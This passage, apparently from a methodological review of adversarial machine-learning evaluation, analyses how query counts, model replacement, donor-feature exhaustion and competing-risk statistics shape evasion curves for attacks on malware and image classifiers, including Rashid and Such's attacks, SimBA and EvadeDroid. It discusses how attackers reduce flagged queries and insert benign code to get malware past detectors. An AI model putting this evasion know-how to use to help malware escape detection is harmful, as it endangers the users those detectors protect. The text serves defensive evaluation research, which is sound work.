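cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where the Qs are numbers of queries, c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. The right costs vary from service to service, so they recommend that evaluators report both numbers and let readers fill in their own costs.

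For image attacks, the total number of queries and the number flagged can be far apart. Boundary Attack made 4,555 queries to reach a given level of change, of which 84% were flagged, while HopSkipJump made 1,752, of which 54% were flagged. In a successful 100-query run of the malware attack in Rashid and Such's studies, all but the last query are flagged, so switching the axis between total and flagged queries would move the curve by just one query. Any service that tracks who submits malware could easily notice such an attack.

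An attacker who wants fewer flagged queries may have to make many more queries in total. Debenedetti and colleagues modified HopSkipJump to cut its flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, but its unflagged queries rose by a factor of 350 to 1,400. They estimate that this would be worthwhile only if one flagged query were as bad for the attacker as about 1,000 unflagged ones. A similar change to another attack, RayS, was more practical. Against a commercial detector of indecent images, it reduced flagged queries from 172 to 79.

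Two later papers criticise this approach. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that the modified attacks are still too noisy, because even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that the framework neglects unflagged queries, since some of the modified attacks make millions of them for every hundred flagged ones. Both objections support plotting the evasion rate against each count separately. A curve that uses only flagged queries could make an attack appear to need few queries when it also makes millions of unflagged ones.

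### When the models change during a run

Morphence, a moving target defence, replaces its models after 1,000 queries, whether they came from one attacker or a thousand ordinary users. An evasion curve that spans a replacement combines results against two sets of models.

The effect on the curve depends on whether the query count resets for each program. If evaluators start each program with a fresh copy of Morphence, a run capped at 500 queries never reaches the change of models, and the curve describes a fixed group of models. With a cap of 2,000, every surviving run reaches the new models at query 1,001, and the curve may jump there. If the count carries over from one program to the next, the models change at different points in different runs. For example, if every program takes 150 queries, the seventh is tested against the old models for its first 100 queries and the new ones for its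 last 50. Averaged over many programs, the jumps would blur into a gradual rise that looks like ordinary progress by the attack.

New models can raise the curve even if they are as strong as the old ones. Suppose that the attack can never get 20% of programs past a given set of models, and that this 20% is chosen independently for each set. The evasion rate then has a ceiling of 80% in a long run against one set, but 96% in a run long enough to try everything against two sets, because only 4% of programs are impossible to disguise against both.

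The evasion rate does not fall when the defence makes old successes obsolete. A program that evades at query 990 counts as a success from then on, although the defence switches to new models ten queries later.

Evaluators can avoid most of the confusion by logging when the models change and drawing a separate curve, starting from zero, for each set of models. They can then resubmit every successful program after the next change and report the share that still evades. If the service receives more than 1,000 queries a day, that share matters more than the original evasion rate for an attacker who needs a day to deliver the malware to a victim.

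## When donor features run out before the budget

An evasion curve can level off even if the defence never reacts, because the attacker may have nothing left to add. In both of Rashid and Such's malware studies, a run ends when the program evades the detector, the run reaches the query cap n_max, or the attack exhausts its donor features. The query budget limits only the runs that reach the cap. Once all the remaining runs have exhausted their donor features, the curve stays flat however high the cap is. Neither paper reports how many runs ended for each reason.

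### An empty list and a full program

Donor exhaustion can mean either that the attack has reached the end of its list of donor features or that the program already contains every feature on the list. In the *MalProtect* version of the attack, these two events can happen hundreds of queries apart.

Each round of Rashid and Such's loop adds the next feature on the list, then a random batch from the whole list. The loop ends when its counter reaches the end of the list. With 1,000 donor features, that takes 1,000 rounds, twice their largest cap of 500 queries.

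The program fills up much sooner. This follows from the published pseudocode and is not a measured result. The size of each random batch is equally likely to be any number from zero to the length of the list, so an average batch contains half of the donor features. Each feature that the program still lacks therefore has an even chance of joining it in the next round. If the list has M features, the expected number still missing after k rounds is about

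M / 2ᵏ.

With 1,000 features, about 500 are missing after one round, 31 after five and one after ten.

The number of rounds until nothing is missing also has a simple average. If R features are missing before a round, the number missing afterwards is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to R. (This ignores the single feature that the loop adds in list order, which only speeds things up.) It follows that the program is full after an average of

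1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

rounds. For 1,000 features, this is 8.5 rounds. Even if all 58,975 DREBIN features were on the list, it would be only 12.6.

Once the donor features run out, the loop submits the same vector repeatedly. A detector that always gives the same answer to the same input will reject it every time, so a run capped at 500 queries could use more than 480 of them on copies. The log would record that the run reached its cap, although it had run out of new versions long before. Against StratDef, which may use a different model for each query, a copy could still evade detection by chance, so the curve could keep rising without any new features.

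If the code behind the *MalProtect* results follows the pseudocode, hardly any run against a fixed detector tests anything new after about 25 queries. The black-box attack's plateau against veto voting would then be poor evidence of how well an attacker could do by making good use of 500 queries. If their lists contained the same features, the black-box and gray-box attacks would also end with the same full program, and any program that evades in that form would count for both. The gray-box attack's lead against veto voting would have to come from versions submitted before the full program, or from a different list.

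An attacker can add every donor feature without having tried every combination. A thousand features allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, and a run of ten rounds tests about ten of them, each containing the one before. A detector might accept a program with a particular set of 300 donor features but reject it with all 1,000, perhaps because so many features look odd together. The attacker could look for such a subset by going back to the original program and adding different batches.

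Rashid and Such's adaptive attack limits the number of features added per round "so as not to exhaust possible perturbations early on". With a limit of 20 and a list of 1,000 features, the random batch adds about 1% of the missing features each round, so about a third of the list is still unused after 100 queries. If the attack also removed 10% of the removable features each round, the program would settle at roughly 90 donor features, and the attack would never run out of features to add. Donor features that the rules don't allow the attacker to remove would still pile up.

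In their moving target study, Rashid and Such describe an attack that changes one feature per query, so it uses up donor features more slowly than the *MalProtect* loop. The black-box attacker works from one benign sample at a time. If that sample offers 80 usable features, the attack can make about 80 queries before exhausting them, while the *MalProtect* loop would add all 80 in about six rounds. Two curves can therefore flatten at very different query budgets when donor features run out.

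### Exhausted runs are not censored runs

Suppose evaluators attack 100 programs with a cap of 200 queries each. Forty programs have evaded by query 60. Another 30 attacks then run out of donor features and stop. The other 30 continue, and 15 of them succeed by query 200.

| Queries allowed | Evaded | Out of donor features | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 200 | 55% | 30% | 15% |

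The evasion rate at 200 queries is 55%. Treating the 30 exhausted runs as censored would give a higher figure under the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the method described earlier for runs that crash. After query 60, 60% of the programs have not evaded. Half of the continuing runs succeed by query 200, so the estimate is calculated as if half of the exhausted runs would have succeeded too. That leaves 30% of the programs that have not evaded, for an estimated evasion rate of 70%.

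The 55% is the share of programs that this attack gets through within 200 queries. The 70% is an estimate of what that share would be if donor features never ran out, assuming the exhausted programs were as easy to disguise as those still running. That assumption can't be confirmed from the log. With unlimited donor features, the share could be anywhere from 55%, if none of the exhausted programs would have evaded, to 85%, if all of them would have.

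A run that ends because it has no donor features left can no longer produce an evasion. Medical statisticians call an event that prevents the event of interest a competing risk, such as a fatal heart attack in a study of cancer relapse. Detection by a stateful defence is also a competing risk if it ends the run.

The Kaplan–Meier method produces impossible totals when evaluators apply it to each competing event separately. In the example, 60 runs are still active when 30 of them run out of donor features, so treating evasions as censored gives an exhaustion rate of 50%. Adding the 70% evasion rate brings the total to 120% of the programs.

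The standard alternative is the cumulative incidence, the probability that a particular event has happened by a given time when other events can happen first. For evasion, it is

I(n) = A₁(e₁ / r₁) + A₂(e₂ / r₂) + … + Aₙ(eₙ / rₙ),

where rₖ is the number of runs active just before query k, eₖ is the number that evade at that query, and Aₖ is the estimated share of all programs still active. Both evasion and exhaustion reduce Aₖ. In the example, 40% of the programs evade by query 60, and 30% are still active after the exhausted runs have stopped. Half of those evade later, which adds 15 percentage points and gives 55%.

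Without crashes or other interruptions, the cumulative incidence is the same as the evasion rate F(n), so most evaluators need only count evasions. The formula is useful when some runs really are censored. Suppose ten of the 30 continuing runs crash just after query 60, and ten of the other 20 evade by query 200. A simple count gives 50%, because it treats the crashed runs as failures. The cumulative incidence is still 55%. It assumes that the crashed runs would have evaded at the same rate as the other continuing runs, but doesn't assume this about the exhausted runs.

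The 70% figure is sometimes useful. If the attack draws one benign sample at random for each program, some runs may end early only because they drew a small sample. The programs in those runs could be much like the others. If so, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is a reasonable guess at what larger samples would achieve. But if all runs share one list of donor features and add one feature per query, every unsuccessful run ends at about the same point. No runs continue past that point, so no statistical method can extend the curve.

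### Stop, or take another benign sample

In the moving target study, Rashid and Such say that their black-box attack may take another benign sample when it has used all the features of the current one. Their gray-box attack stops when it runs out of features, since its list already covers the benign samples available to the attacker. The paper doesn't report how often the black-box attack switched to another benign sample.

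Suppose, in the same invented example, that a second benign sample helps 12 of the 30 exhausted programs evade detection by query 120. A third helps 6 of the remaining 18 by query 180, and a fourth helps none before the cap.

| Policy | Evasion rate at 200 queries | Failed runs out of donors | Failed runs stopped by the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after one sample | 55% | 30 | 15 |
| Allow one replacement | 67% | 18 | 15 |
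| Keep taking new samples | 73% | 0 | 27 |

The detector, the programs and the cap are the same in all three rows. With unlimited replacements, every failed run has used all 200 queries, so n_max is the number of queries spent before failure. If runs stop after one sample, two thirds of the failed runs have used only 60 queries, and raising the cap to 1,000 could help at most 15 programs.

The right policy depends on the attacker. Anyone can download benign apps, so a rule that ends the attack after one benign sample is hard to justify for Android malware. That rule makes more sense if the evaluation is about an attacker who has only one particular piece of benign code, or if adding more donor code would make the program too large to use.

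Evaluators also need to say whether an attack keeps its earlier additions when a new sample arrives. If it does, the program keeps growing, and each version depends on the ones before it. Otherwise, the attack returns to the original program and makes a fresh attempt. Rashid and Such don't specify which theirs does.

The two attacks are harder to compare because their policies differ. As described, the gray-box attack adds features, while the black-box attack can also take new samples and, on the Android collections, remove features. The gray-box attacker therefore knows more but seems to have fewer ways to continue. This could help explain its lower average on AndroZoo, but not its higher average on DREBIN.

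### Does a short list of features matter?

On SLEIPNIR, the rules allow only additions, so the attacker can't remove an unhelpful feature or make room for a different combination. Once the program is full, the run ends unless the attacker starts again from the original. The restriction may lower the evasion rate, as Rashid and Such suggest, either by ending runs early or by leaving only weaker changes to try. Counting the exhausted runs would distinguish the two explanations.

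One experiment by Rashid and Such appears to directly test the effect of the list's length. They trained neural networks with no added defence on the full set of features and on only 500, then ran the gray-box attack on both.

| Collection | Full features | Evasion rate, full | Evasion rate, 500 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 58,975 | 98.6% | 100% |
| SLEIPNIR | 22,761 | 99.5% | 100% |

With 500 features, every program evaded before the attack ran out of donor features. The paper concludes that the number of features doesn't seem to affect its results. If it used the same test programs as elsewhere, about three more programs evaded with the shorter list on DREBIN and one more on SLEIPNIR, which could easily be chance.

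The experiment shows that a short list of donor features can be enough against an undefended network, but it is weaker evidence about harder detectors. The researchers chose the 500 features for their statistical association with the class, so the short list kept many of the most useful donor features and dropped mostly weak ones. The reduced network also has no other inputs, so each donor feature has more effect on its output. It would be better to repeat the test against veto voting, where the attacks failed to disguise many programs.

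### Image attacks that use up their directions

Some image attacks have a similar limit. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, which changes a picture along a fixed set of directions, using each at most once. In the basic version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. The attack picks a direction at random, adds a small step, and keeps the change if the classifier becomes less confident of the correct class. Otherwise, it tries subtracting the step.

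Each step also uses up some of the permitted distortion. The directions are at right angles to one another, so after T steps of size ε the overall size of the change is at most √T × ε. If evaluators allow a total change of ρ, the attack can be sure of staying within the limit for only

(ρ / ε)²

kept steps. With ε = 0.2, the value that Guo and colleagues used, and an invented limit of ρ = 5, that is 625 steps. Allowing for directions that fail, this would take on the order of 1,000 queries. An attack that had used up its allowance would then stall whatever its query budget. Halving the step size would allow four times as many steps, so the position of the plateau would depend on how the evaluators set up the attack.

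Guo and colleagues limited the number of iterations but not the distortion, so their published curves don't show this stall. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that the method also can't undo a poor step, because all later directions are at right angles to it. Their Square Attack uses nearly the whole distortion allowance from the start and then rearranges the changes, instead of using up the allowance as it goes.

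SimBA also has a low-frequency version that changes broad patterns of light and dark instead of single pixels. In this version, 98% of the sampled directions reduced the classifier's confidence, compared with 73% for pixels. The attack starts with the lowest 1/8 of the frequencies and adds another 1/32 whenever it runs out of directions, much as the malware attacker takes another benign sample. The table gives results for attacks on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

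| Goal | Directions | Median queries | Average queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | Pixels | 944 | 1,665 | 98.6% |
| Any wrong class | Low frequencies | 582 | 1,283 | 97.8% |
| One chosen class | Pixels | 7,038 | 7,899 | 100% |
| One chosen class | Low frequencies | 4,854 | 8,824 | 96.5% |

The low-frequency version starts faster but ends with a lower success rate. For attacks that accept any wrong class, the final rates differ by only eight pictures, which is weak evidence. For attacks that aim for a chosen class, they differ by 35 pictures, far too many for chance. The paper's text puts the failures for these targeted attacks at about 2.5%, but its table implies 3.5%. Adding frequencies during the attack didn't close the gap within the 30,000-iteration limit.

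A malware attacker who uses only the most common benign features may face the same trade-off. A short list could disguise most programs quickly but lack features that a few programs need to evade detection, so the attack's curve might start above that of a slower attack with a longer list and end below it.

### EvadeDroid and its donor apps

Bostani and Moonsamy (2021) apply donor features to working apps in *EvadeDroid*. Their attack takes pieces of code, each built around an API call, from benign Android apps and inserts them into malware behind a condition that is never true. To choose donors, Bostani and Moonsamy ranked 2,000 benign apps by how closely their instruction sequences resembled those of malware. They then attacked five detectors with 1,000 malicious apps.

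The paper reports evasion rates of 80% to 95% "with only 1-9 queries". Those query counts are averages, and the cap was 20. The inserted code could increase an app's size by at most 50%. The next table compares the main attack, which uses the detector's scores to decide which pieces to keep, with a simpler attack that sees only labels and keeps every random piece.

| Detector | Evasion rate, guided | Average queries | Evasion rate, random | Average queries |
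|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 88.9% | 3 | 79.7% | 4 |
| Sec-SVM | 85.1% | 9 | 78.2% | 9 |
| ADE-MA | 86.0% | 2 | 82.7% | 2 |
| MaMaDroid | 94.8% | 1 | 94.8% | 1 |
| Opcode-SVM | 79.6% | 3 | 66.6% | 1 |

(DREBIN here is the detector that came with the collection of the same name.)

A larger query budget would probably not have helped the remaining 5% to 20% of apps evade detection. Bostani and Moonsamy varied the cap and found that 20 queries were nearly enough to reach the highest evasion rate. Their test on five commercial antivirus products also suggests this. With a cap of ten queries, the attack got 64% to 100% of the malware that each product had detected past that product, using one or two queries on average. Against one product, 17 of 54 apps still failed.

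The size limit doesn't look like the main cause either. Raising it above 30% made little difference, and going above 50% made none. The average size increase was only 15% to 18%. It was hardly larger for Sec-SVM, where the random attack inserted nine pieces, than for MaMaDroid, where it inserted one.

That leaves the donor set, the search and the detectors. The search matters for Opcode-SVM, because the guided attack did 13 percentage points better with the same donors and cap, but it made no difference for MaMaDroid. A run of 20 queries can try at most 20 pieces of code, and the donor apps probably supplied many more, so few runs are likely to have exhausted the set. The pieces may instead be so similar that trying more of them adds little.

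Bostani and Moonsamy report that choosing donors similar to malware reduced the number of queries. SimBA's results are a reason to check whether this selection also lowers the highest evasion rate the attack can reach. Evaluators could rerun only the failed apps, first with a much higher query cap and the same donors, then with the original cap and pieces from benign apps that the ranking had rejected. If only the second change helped, the donor set was limiting the evasion rate.

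The published EvadeDroid loop can also hide exhaustion, because it queries the detector before checking whether the new piece fits within the size limit. If an app had no room left, the attack would keep using queries on versions it has to discard, and the log would show a run stopped by the query cap.

### Plotting all the outcomes

A plot of the evasion rate alone doesn't show how many runs are still active. To show this, evaluators can divide the full height of the plot into three bands at each query count: runs that have evaded detection, runs that have exhausted their donor features, and runs still going. The top edge of the lowest band is the ordinary evasion curve. If a stateful defence can end runs, the plot needs a fourth band for the runs it has blocked.

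The evaluators should move a run into the exhausted band when the attack can no longer produce a new permitted version of the program, even if it keeps sending queries. They can detect this by comparing each submission with earlier ones from the same run and logging how many permitted donor features the program still lacks. If the detector's answers vary, a repeated copy can evade it by chance without any new features, so these evasions need their own colour.

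In the example with 100 programs, the bands at 200 queries would be 55%, 30% and 15%. The bands show that a higher cap might help 15 of the 45 remaining programs, while the other 30 need new donor features or a fresh start.
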